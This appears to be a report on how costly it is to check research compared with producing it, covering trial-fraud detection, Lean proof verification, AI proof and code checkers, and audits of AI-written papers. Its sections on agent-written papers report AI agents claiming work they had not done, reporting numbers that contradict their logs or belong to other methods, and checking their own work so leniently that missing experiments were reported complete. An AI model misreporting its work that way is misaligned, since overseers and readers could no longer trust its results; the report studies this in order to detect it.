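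### What patient records add

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of *Anaesthesia*, has tried to detect false data both from printed summaries and from individual patients' records. The method for summaries relies on randomisation. If researchers assign patients to groups by chance, the groups' average age, height and so on should differ about as much as chance predicts. Averages that are much too different or much too similar suggest that something is wrong. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that Carlisle applied this method to 5,087 published trials and found extreme values in more than 80.

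Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he also obtained a spreadsheet with each patient's measurements. He counted data as false if they included, for example, duplicated blocks, impossible values or incorrect calculations, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. He called trials "zombie" if he considered them fatally flawed.

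| | Trials | With false data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Some of this difference comes from the choice of trials. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for records only for trials that had already raised suspicion. After that, the journal routinely requested them from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most papers. Even then, more than 40% of the trials with records had false data, so prior suspicion can't explain most of the gap. Those seven countries may still have differed from the rest, and Carlisle acknowledges that his expectations about them could have affected his judgment.

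The patient records helped because they contain far more numbers that can be wrong. A typical paper gave ten means and standard deviations for the patients' initial measurements, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. In one spreadsheet, Carlisle found copied segments only after sorting 536 rows by age, height and weight. When he applied his randomisation test to the printed summaries, 84% of the trials with false data did not reach the threshold for suspicion.

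Occasionally the paper alone was enough to reveal a problem. One trial reported 32 rates, such as 26 patients out of 100, and the first number was even every time. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and the rates were independent, the chance of this would be about one in four billion.

Carlisle's figures don't measure recall, because no answer key exists. He missed some false data on a first reading. In one trial he noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision, after which the authors explained that a medical student had made up the data. He also says the most important problem with his paper is that it records his opinion. The paper gives the number of trials with false data as 73 in one place and 74 in another, an inconsistency that any reader can spot and that doesn't affect the conclusion.

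### Auditing published trials

Patient records are often unavailable after publication, so people who audit published trials have to look for other evidence. Matthew Jané and Kutenda Mvududu founded Audit Clinical Evidence (ACE) to do this. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes ACE's methods. The auditors run GRIM, GRIMMER and similar tests, use software to look for duplicated images, and compare each article with trial registrations, ethics documents and related publications. They publish every report with its code so that others can repeat the checks.

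ACE's first audit examined three trials from 2019 of exercise as a treatment for depression in people with heart failure. In the table of depression scores, seven of the nine pairs of means and standard deviations were impossible. The auditors had to compare all three papers to find that the trials shared patient characteristics and results, although the papers listed three different ethics approval numbers and did not cite each other.

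The claimed benefit was also about three standard deviations. *How Do We Deal With Seriously Problematic Research?* (Health Nerd, 2026) compares this with about one for Ozempic's effect on body weight. The post also points out incorrect p-values that the audit missed, even though it was detailed and covered only three short papers. The audit also could not establish whether the trials had taken place.

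The second audit concerned a small trial of resistance training for depression in older adults. Its tables label standard errors as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people in the group, so in a group of 16 it is a quarter of the standard deviation. If the treatment lowers depression by 2 points and the standard deviation is 4 points, the effect is 0.5 standard deviations, but a reader who mistakes the standard error of 1 for the standard deviation will calculate an effect of 2. Jané and Mvududu found 24 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones) that reported an effect for this trial, and in 19 of them the effect was artificially large.

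Kirkham's *INSPECT-SR Guidance* on detecting untrustworthy trials also looks beyond the printed numbers, with checks for retractions, problems with ethical approval, and discrepancies between a paper and its registration. A reader can do these checks without patients' data, but needs sources other than the paper.

### How the costs compare

Checking for errors that make the printed numbers inconsistent takes far less time than producing the research. Experiments and their analysis usually take months, while GRIM takes a minute by hand and statcheck can process thousands of papers automatically. Reviewing statcheck's alarms takes a little longer. If Schmidt needed five minutes for each of the 18 alarms on his paper, finding the four real errors would have taken 90 minutes, or about 23 minutes each.

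Checking patient records takes more work, but it can still be little work compared with running a trial. Carlisle spent hours on some spreadsheets and more than 24 hours on one. If the average was five hours, all 153 would have taken 765 hours, or about 11 hours for each trial in which he found false data. Getting anyone to act on an error is often harder than finding it. Health Nerd has posted around a hundred comments on PubPeer, many about very serious problems, and fewer than 10% have led to any action by editors.

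Inventing data may take less time than checking it. Making up a spreadsheet could take an afternoon, while Carlisle spent a day or more on a single zombie trial. Carlisle also notes that authors could use his methods to check their own data, "authentic or not", so a forger can remove copied blocks and impossible values before submitting the paper.

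## When is a proof easier to check than to find?

Checking a mathematical proof avoids most of the problems of checking a clinical trial, because a proof written out in full contains everything needed to judge it. But mathematicians leave out steps that they expect other experts to fill in, so checking a proof can include finding part of it. A reader can spend an afternoon verifying a step introduced by "it follows easily that", and sometimes the conclusion doesn't follow.

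A well-known false proof shows how different checkers deal with a bad step. Suppose *a* and *b* are the same nonzero number. Then *a*² = *ab*. Subtracting *b*² from both sides and factorising gives (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling *a* − *b* leaves *a* + *b* = *b*, so 2*b* = *b* and 2 = 1. The mistake is the cancellation, which divides by *a* − *b*, and *a* − *b* is zero.

A human referee will spot the cancelled zero in seconds. But in a real paper, the cancelled quantity might fill half a page and be zero only in one special case, and a tired referee could miss it. An AI reader, meaning a language model that reads the proof and lists suspected errors, works faster but can also miss the step, or object to a valid one. A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Its rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof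 that the factor isn't zero. The author can't supply one here, so the program rejects the step.

A referee or an AI reader has to find any gaps in a proof, whereas a proof assistant requires the author to show that there are none by translating the whole argument into a formal language. This translation, called formalisation, can take far more work than writing the proof for human readers, but afterwards anyone can rerun the check on a computer. With a proof assistant, whether checking a proof is easier than finding it therefore depends largely on how much work formalisation takes.

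### What a proof assistant guarantees

In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a theorem consists of an exact statement and a proof that breaks down into applications of a few basic rules. Authors rarely write out these applications. They use commands that search for them, or have an AI model write the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every application. Since this check is the same wherever a proof came from, a proof by an unreliable model that passes deserves as much trust as one by a careful mathematician. A bug in the kernel could let an invalid proof through, but the kernel is short enough for experts to inspect closely.

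Lean guarantees that the statement follows from the axioms, so people still have to check both. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, uses three standard axioms, but an author can add another in one line, even the theorem itself. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a single command exposes such additions by printing every axiom behind a theorem. It also warns about "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a step without proof, and about a shortcut that relies on a much larger program for part of the checking. Someone must also make sure that Lean read the right file. In an exchange on the Lean community's chat site (Washburn and Böving, 2025), Böving pointed out that the main file in Washburn's P versus NP project was empty, so Lean had checked nothing.

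Deciding whether the formal statement means what its author intended takes more judgment. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because the answer must also be a natural number. A conjecture that involves subtraction can therefore mean one thing on paper and another in Lean. noze notes that such a slip produces no warning and results in a true theorem that is different from the one in the title.

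Lean also does not check who had an idea first. In August 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, which could be wrong even if all the proofs are valid.

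### The Kepler conjecture and the cost of formalisation

For a long time formalisation took so much work that hardly anyone used it for new results. The best-known exception is the mathematician Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which was formalised after referees could not finish checking it. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, where they fill about 74% of the space. Hales announced his proof in 1998, after about six years of work, some of it with the student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had roughly 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

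The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After more than four years, they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify it. An editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway.

Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalise the proof, which he expected to take about 20 years of one person's work. A team finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. During the project, Hales and several colleagues published corrections to the original text, none of which overturned the theorem. Certification took 16 years from the announcement, more than twice as long as finding the proof.

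Even simple mathematics used to be slow to formalise. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk estimated in the 2000s that one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week to formalise. At that rate, the 250 pages of OpenAI's ten results would have taken one person almost five years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also formalised them. Finding all ten cost about $2,000 in computing, excluding the formalisation.

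Mathematicians can also use AI to formalise their own results. A project page on Reservoir (2026), a registry of Lean software, describes how one mathematician and AI agents formalised a theorem from plasma physics in ten days in March 2026. They produced 10,445 lines of Lean, and the mathematician wrote 229 prompts. This was a much smaller job than formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

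Another approach is to have the AI search for a proof in Lean from the start. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) tested this at scale on open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. No person has to read the model's failed attempts, however many there are, because the proof assistant discards them.

The checker's advantage is largest when the proof is too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), or 435,000 pages at 40 lines to a page. A computer can check every line, so people who want to know whether the theorem is true need to read only its statement, the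 definitions it uses and the list of axioms, though they may not learn *why* it is true.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

A proof from the same month also shows how long it takes people to read an AI's work. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which goes back to 2008, concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

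*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of a variable is the average squared change in *f* when that variable flips. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture was that, however many variables *f* has, some variable always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of *f* and *d* is its degree. If so, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

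The phrase "however many variables there are" is easy to lose in a formal statement. A standard inequality already shows that in a polynomial with *n* variables, at least one has an influence of 4*v*/*n* or more. If the Lean version let the bound shrink as *n* grows, the theorem would be easy to prove but useless for the question about quantum computers, because 4*v*/*n* is close to zero when there are a million variables. Lean would accept either version, so a person has to check which one was proved.

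The proof came from a research system at Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, running a non-public Anthropic model. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) reports that the system wrote its first complete proof on the third day of a run and then checked it in Lean. That proof gave a bound of (*v*/*d*)²². The system later improved the exponent to 11 and then to 7, and Lean checked each version. After each improvement, a referee would have had to reread the changed parts and anything that depended on them.

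Human experts probably took longer to check the proof than the three days the system needed to find it. PSI told Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, about the proof several weeks before announcing it on 6 November. Aaronson put the company in touch with four specialists who had recently settled a special case. They worked through the proof with help from Anthropic's public models and wrote a simpler version, Blanc, Docter and colleagues' *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), dated 10 November. Their check therefore took several weeks at most. If each of the four spent 40 hours on it, it would have taken 160 hours of expert work.

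The specialists did more than look for errors. Blanc and colleagues explain how each step relates to earlier research, and accept a weaker bound to make the main ideas easier to see. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson admits that he doesn't yet understand the proof, but believes it because Lean has checked it and experts have understood it. Lean rules out a bad step, while the experts would probably notice if it had checked the wrong theorem.

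Checking the proof looks much easier than finding it if "finding" includes the years before the run. Researchers had worked on the conjecture since 2008, some of them as the main focus of their careers, and the system drew on their results. An attempted proof from 2019 was wrong, and its authors withdrew it. In total, finding the proof took 18 years of effort by many people, while checking it took a few weeks of reading.

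Turturean also disproves a related conjecture that two other researchers published in 2023, by giving a single function for which it fails. The counterexample is easy to check because the calculation takes about a paragraph, but nobody had published it in the previous three years.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In a larger release on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, with formal checks for only some of the proofs. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three, in algebraic geometry, has the date 18 September in its file name, so the mistake may have gone unnoticed for almost three weeks before the release.

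Producing the results took little time. OpenAI estimates that each one took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, or about 1,100 hours for 372 results (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). The estimate may leave out failed attempts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). At three hours each, they would have taken 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results.

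Voss (2026) reports in *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* that Lean had verified 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts by 7 October. Readers still had to check the other 419, and OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that checking a dense proof line by line can take a human reviewer days. At three working days each, checking the 419 manuscripts would take one expert about 10,000 hours, or five working years. That is about nine times the estimate for producing all 372 results, though a little less than the estimate that includes failed attempts. An hour of a specialist's time also costs far more than an hour of ChatGPT Pro.

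The withdrawals required much less work. Once someone had located the wrong sign, an expert could confirm it and follow the references to the two dependent papers. Formalising the argument would have exposed the mistake before publication, since a proof assistant rejects a step that fails with the sign as written. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others clarified assumptions or updated a citation. Within three days, OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. Nobody could have read all the others by then, so this figure is not an error rate.

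Some mathematicians objected to being left to do the checking. In a statement quoted by 金融界, a group of professional mathematicians complained that they had not asked for the release and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The company's spokesperson described corrections as part of an iterative process and welcomed scrutiny. Leaving the checking to readers after publication takes OpenAI little effort, but the readers are unpaid and did not choose how much there is to check.

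### AI readers

An AI reader could take over some of this reading without anyone having to formalise the proof. To do this reliably, it would need to recognise bad steps. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do so, using 80 problems from ten recent mathematics olympiads, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions. The researchers removed unsuitable ones, leaving 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Human experts, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, graded every step with access to the official solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

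Grading alone took longer than producing the solutions. It required more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution, while Gemini took at most about 15 minutes to write each one.

The comparison between the models' own abilities gave the opposite result. Pandit and colleagues had each of the three models check its own solutions. On all but a few problems, each model correctly judged a larger share of the steps than it had got right.

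A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures. The second share was higher, so all three models generally rejected more wrong steps than right ones. But a model can do that and still miss many errors. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, labelled most steps as correct regardless of who wrote them.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models as checkers, and the weaker ones approved nearly everything. The published scores for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 was the best checker, with an average accuracy of 87% across right and wrong steps. When asked to find the first wrong step in a solution, or to confirm that there was none, it averaged 71%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but among the models tested, those that were better at solving hard problems tended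 to be better at checking, so some ability to solve may be necessary for checking.

In one error that a checker missed, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only a single input. The expert noticed that the equality held at just one point, but the checker, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, approved the step without mentioning the gap. Every line of such an argument may look reasonable, so the checker has to determine what else the claim would require.

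Giving a checker more time to reason helped. One open model, gpt-oss-120B, improved its score from 61 to 75 when it could reason at length. A smaller model from the same family did not improve when the researchers took a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks. Pandit and colleagues suggest that many quick checks can't replace a slow one because a checker needs to think through each step in order.

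Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) applies more computing to whole papers. One AI agent divides a paper into sections and allocates more computing to the harder ones. Other agents examine each section in depth with access to the full paper. A final agent combines their reports and searches the web to check for invented references or theorems. Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on the mathematics and computer science papers with equation or proof errors in SPOT, the collection of natural errors confirmed by the original authors. There were 26 such papers, with 29 errors.

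PAT found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%). A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model this version of PAT runs on, found 16 (55.2%). The best result in the original SPOT study was 21.1%, but the grading was stricter, which may account for part of the improvement. In one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim about a type of function when given a single request, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

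These figures measure recall on papers that all contain an error, so they do not show how often PAT would report an error in a sound proof. The errors were also already public, so some of the corrections may have been in the model's training data, or the final agent could have found one on the web. With only 29 errors, each one changes recall by more than three percentage points.

PAT has also read papers whose errors nobody had yet found. Authors could use an earlier version before submitting to two computer science conferences, STOC in November 2025 and ICML in January 2026, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. The organisers gave the reports only to the authors. In a survey, 11.6% of 124 STOC respondents and 35.4% of 733 ICML respondents reported that it had found substantial gaps in their theoretical results, which Jayaram and colleagues define as errors that took more than an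 hour to fix. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months and that forced them to change or add seven or eight pages.

Many of these errors would probably have survived ordinary peer review, because STOC's referees rarely check a proof in full. The survey may overstate how common they are, since it covered at most about one in five or six submissions, and authors who had received a useful report may have been more willing to answer. Only 55.8% of the STOC respondents thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and some complained that PAT had called a valid argument wrong. An author who knows the proof can often dismiss such an objection quickly, but a referee would have to work through the argument first.

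## Can errors in code and data analysis be found without redoing the work?

A complete mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, but a paper based on data or computer experiments only summarises the work behind it. How much a checker can find depends on how much of that work they examine or redo. They can read the paper, read the code, compare the paper with the code and its logs (the records a program writes as it runs), rerun the analysis, or rewrite it independently. Each of these usually takes more effort than the one before, but a check that takes more effort doesn't always catch more errors.

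### A leak in the test data

Suppose a team trains a model to predict which patients will return to hospital within a month. The team has records of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 returned. Because returning patients are rare, its script adds eight copies of each one's record, which makes 1,800 rows, half of them for returning patients. The script then sets aside a random 20% of the rows to test the model and trains it on the rest. The team reports that the model identifies 95% of the returning patients in the test data.

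The script should have set aside the test patients before copying anything. Instead, almost every returning patient in the test data also appears in the training data, because the chance that all eight of a test row's duplicates also ended up in the test data is about 0.2⁸, or less than three in a million. A model could therefore get a perfect score by labelling a patient "returning" whenever the same record is in the training data, but it would identify no returning patients at another hospital. Machine-learning researchers call this mistake leakage. Suppose that with the steps in the right order, the team's model identifies only 60% of returning patients.

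The paper describes these steps in one sentence, which states that the classes were balanced by oversampling and that 20% of the data was held out for testing. That sentence would describe a correct script as accurately as it describes the faulty one.

| Check | Errors it can expose | What it reveals about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | Inconsistent numbers, an unsuitable test, a conclusion that doesn't follow | Nothing |
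| Reading the code | Bugs, undisclosed steps, missing scripts | Two steps are in the wrong order, if the checker notices |
| Comparing the paper with the code and logs | Numbers from the wrong run, experiments that never took place, settings that differ from the description | The log records 360 test rows, but 20% of 1,000 patients is 200 |
| Rerunning the analysis | Missing files, broken software, results that don't come out again | Nothing: the 95% comes out again |
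| Rewriting it independently | Bugs that recur on every run, results that depend on undescribed choices | A script with the right order gives 60%, but the checker still has to find out why |

Rerunning the script unchanged takes more work than reading the two lines, and it would make the paper look correct. Rerunning becomes useful once someone suspects that the two steps are in the wrong order. Swapping them and running the script again then produces an error witness, a score of 60% instead of the paper's 95%.

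### Reading the code

Few referees have time to read thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, but AI agents can now do it for them. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues tested a system called AuditOwl on 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. AuditOwl compares a paper's claims with its code, then makes a second pass to try to refute the discrepancies it found. It retrieved code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. It rated 388 of them as medium or high severity.

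Most of these alarms appear to be real. Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 findings from 30 papers and judged 1.7% of them incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. The findings were quick to confirm because each cited specific places in the paper and code, and about half came with a test the researchers could run. This lowers *V* in the formula from the start of the report, the effort of confirming or dismissing an alarm.

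Most of the discrepancies AuditOwl found were missing code or differences between the method in the paper and the method in the code, which don't necessarily make a result wrong. Only 8% of the papers had code that AuditOwl could locate for every result it traced. The researchers assessed only the errors that AuditOwl reported, so their ratings measure its precision, not how many errors it missed.

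*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring recall. It compares agents' findings with problems that people reported publicly after trying to use the code of 1,149 machine-learning papers. Without running any code, the best agent found at least one related problem for about 90% of the papers. That is a lenient standard when a paper has several problems. People are also most likely to report problems that stop them from running the code, and the leak in the hospital script doesn't stop it from running.

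### Comparing papers with the work behind them

*Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of open scientific problems, is the largest test so far of checking AI-written papers against their code and logs. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, such as determining how much hardware noise makes a quantum algorithm fail. They also set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet.

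Nine AI agents attempted all 15 problems. Each received the original paper, its code and data, and a full description of the conditions, and had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched an agent for up to five rounds if it stopped before it considered its work complete. GPT-6-Astra, one of the nine agents, then judged each submission by answering a detailed list of questions about it.

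Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Only one paper was both honest and complete, and none met the standard the scientist had set. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work the agent had not completed in 68. Some papers had several of these problems.

A paper failed the integrity check if it failed even one question, but most of the failing papers had more serious problems. If passing 90% of the questions had been enough, 104 papers would still have failed.

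Many of the mismatches could not have been found by reading only the paper. *Beyond fabrication*, which reanalysed the judge's verdicts, gives the examples of a paper that reports 400 rounds of training when the logs record 320, and another that reports ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent ran nine. Neither number looks suspicious, but a reader with the logs can check it by looking up the right line.

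The agents had access to the same logs but often failed to catch their own mistakes. The researchers read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its work. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two sizes, but its launch script included only one size. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launch script. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Checking against the original plan would have revealed the missing experiments.

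### Is checking really 31 times faster?

The agents took 1,942.81 hours to produce the 135 papers, or about 14.4 hours each. The judge took 62.95 hours to evaluate them, or about 28 minutes each, so producing a paper took about 31 times as long as evaluating it. These are elapsed times, so they don't measure how much the agents or the judge spent on computing.

The evaluation figure may leave out some of the work of checking. The judge graded every paper four times and the researchers combined the verdicts by majority vote, but *Into the Unknown* gives only one total for evaluation time. That total may already cover all four rounds. If it covers only one, the four rounds together took about 252 hours.

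The judge also depended on people to decide what to look for. An AI model drafted the task descriptions and questions, and the scientists then made 112 edits. One edit changed a requirement from improving on the "vast majority" of five test functions to improving on at least four. Another corrected which chemical elements a dataset contained. *Into the Unknown* reports no hours for this work, but at 10 hours per problem, the total would be 150 hours.

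| Time included in checking | Hours of checking | Hours of production per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|
| The reported total | 63 | 31 |
| The reported total and 150 hours of scientists' work | 213 | 9 |
| Four rounds of grading at 63 hours each | 252 | 8 |
| Four rounds and 150 hours of scientists' work | 402 | 5 |

On any of these assumptions, checking takes less time than production. But each set of questions was used to check nine papers. Checking a single paper would still take 10 hours of a scientist's time, plus 28 minutes of grading. Producing the paper took 14.4 hours, only about 1.4 times as long, and an hour of a scientist's time may cost more than an hour of an agent's.

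The ratio also depends on the judge's verdicts being right. To test this, the researchers asked scientists who had written the original papers to read three AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with the scientists on all 41 points about whether a follow-up had achieved its goal. It agreed on 104 of 133 points (78%) about major weaknesses the scientists would raise as referees, but on only 35 of 73 (48%) about scientific quality and impact. Because the scientists were mostly listing faults, this comparison shows little about how often the judge criticises sound work.

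False criticism could matter a great deal under such a strict standard. The integrity check had about 18 questions per paper. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of them at random, it would fail a flawless paper about 17% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁸). A majority vote reduces random mistakes like these, but not mistakes the judge makes every time.

GPT-6-Astra was fairly consistent. When it graded 52 papers four times each, it gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The two models also disagreed with each other. *Beyond fabrication* used Claude Opus 5.5 to regrade 30 of the papers, with the same questions but different software for running the judge. Claude passed 12 papers on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six.

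Claude passed seven of the 24 papers that GPT-6-Astra had failed. At that rate, about 33 of the 114 failures in the whole benchmark would become passes, though most of the 135 papers would still fail. This estimate is rough because the 30 papers were not a simple random sample. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, which makes it less likely that GPT-6-Astra ranked them highest just because OpenAI also made the judge.

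No paper met all the conditions, so the 31 to 1 ratio describes the time it takes to reject papers. A paper that passed would need more checking before anyone could rely on it, because the logs can be accurate even if the experiment was badly designed.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* found that invented data was rarely the main integrity problem in AI-written papers. The researchers traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 211 were results, not settings or extraction errors, and 53 of the results lacked proper support. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For example, one paper gave its new method a score of 0.9992, which came from the method it was supposed to improve on.

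Searching the files for the number would miss most errors of this kind, since it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The agents had saved so many results that the search found a match 88% of the time even when the researchers had slightly altered a number to make sure it was wrong.

The researchers therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label each matching entry in the files. If *C* is the set of words around the number and *E* is the set of words labelling the entry, the score is:

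score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share, and the denominator keeps long, general descriptions from scoring highly just because of their length. The program certifies a number only if the best score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the scores of ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for a reported 0.8749. The decoys are there because a false number might match an entry with a suitable label by coincidence.

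One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, which matched an entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those (92%) were properly supported. However, it certified only about a third of the supported results, after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised 95% of the supported results but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, whereas the program accepted seven. The program is therefore better for certifying numbers automatically, and the language model is better for deciding which of the remaining numbers a person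 should check first.

The program also checks many more numbers than the judge in *Into the Unknown*, which used only two or three questions per paper to check whether numbers could be traced. Claude Opus 5.5's papers did slightly better than GPT-5.6-Sol's on the judge's integrity questions, but the program certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude's papers, compared with 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's. This may be because Claude reported its main results correctly but was less careful with the rest.

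Tracing a number to the right run doesn't show that the run was sound. In the hospital example, the program could confirm the 95% because the log would contain that result.

### Rerunning the analysis

Until recently, AI was little help in rerunning published analyses. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (2025), the economist Abel Brodeur and co-authors randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some had it do the checking with only minimal guidance. The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results at similar rates, but the human-only teams' success rate was 57 percentage points higher than the AI-led teams'. The human-only teams also found more major errors, an average of 0.7 more per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1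 more than the AI-led teams.

By July 2026, AI agents could rerun machine-learning experiments on a large scale. SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used them to audit all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, the top 0.7% of nearly 24,000 submissions. SAI's system downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper. The audit didn't compare the agents with human teams, so it doesn't show whether agents have caught up with people.

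According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, authors had released code for 104 of the papers, and SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. Another Chinese report, 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), also gives 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The eight papers are therefore 7.6% of 105 or 8.7% of 92, depending on which total is right.

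These low figures don't mean that more than 90% of the papers were wrong, because common problems such as missing files, incomplete instructions and broken software dependencies can prevent a reproduction even if the original result was correct. Four papers relied on AI models that are no longer available, so nobody can reproduce those results exactly.

SAI reproduced a median of 28% to 30% of the claims per paper, or 42% to 50% when it left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or did not have the hardware for. Even then, about half or more of a typical paper's claims did not come out as reported. Neither article counts how many of these failures were due to wrong results.

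In two cases from the audit, comparing a paper with its released files was enough to find a problem without rerunning any experiments. The main advantage claimed for one paper's method was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. In the released model, 6.31% of the parameters were trained, about eight times as many. Another paper included a table of scores from an AI judge, but the released code contained neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores. The released files contradict the 0.77% figure, whereas the scores in the table lack supporting evidence but could still be correct.

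SAI estimated that rerunning everything would cost a median of about $8,900 per paper at Google Cloud's public prices. The cost would exceed $100,000 for 17 papers and would be almost $2.2 million for one. A rerun avoids the original authors' failed attempts and most of their labour, but it still incurs the cost of the computing behind the published results.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, tried a cheaper approach from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Its *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructed coding agents to reproduce the major claims of papers accepted at the conference. The company offered the first 750 people who signed up $20 each in computing credit, about 0.2% of SAI's median estimate of the cost of a full rerun. An automated judge checked the logbooks that participants submitted.

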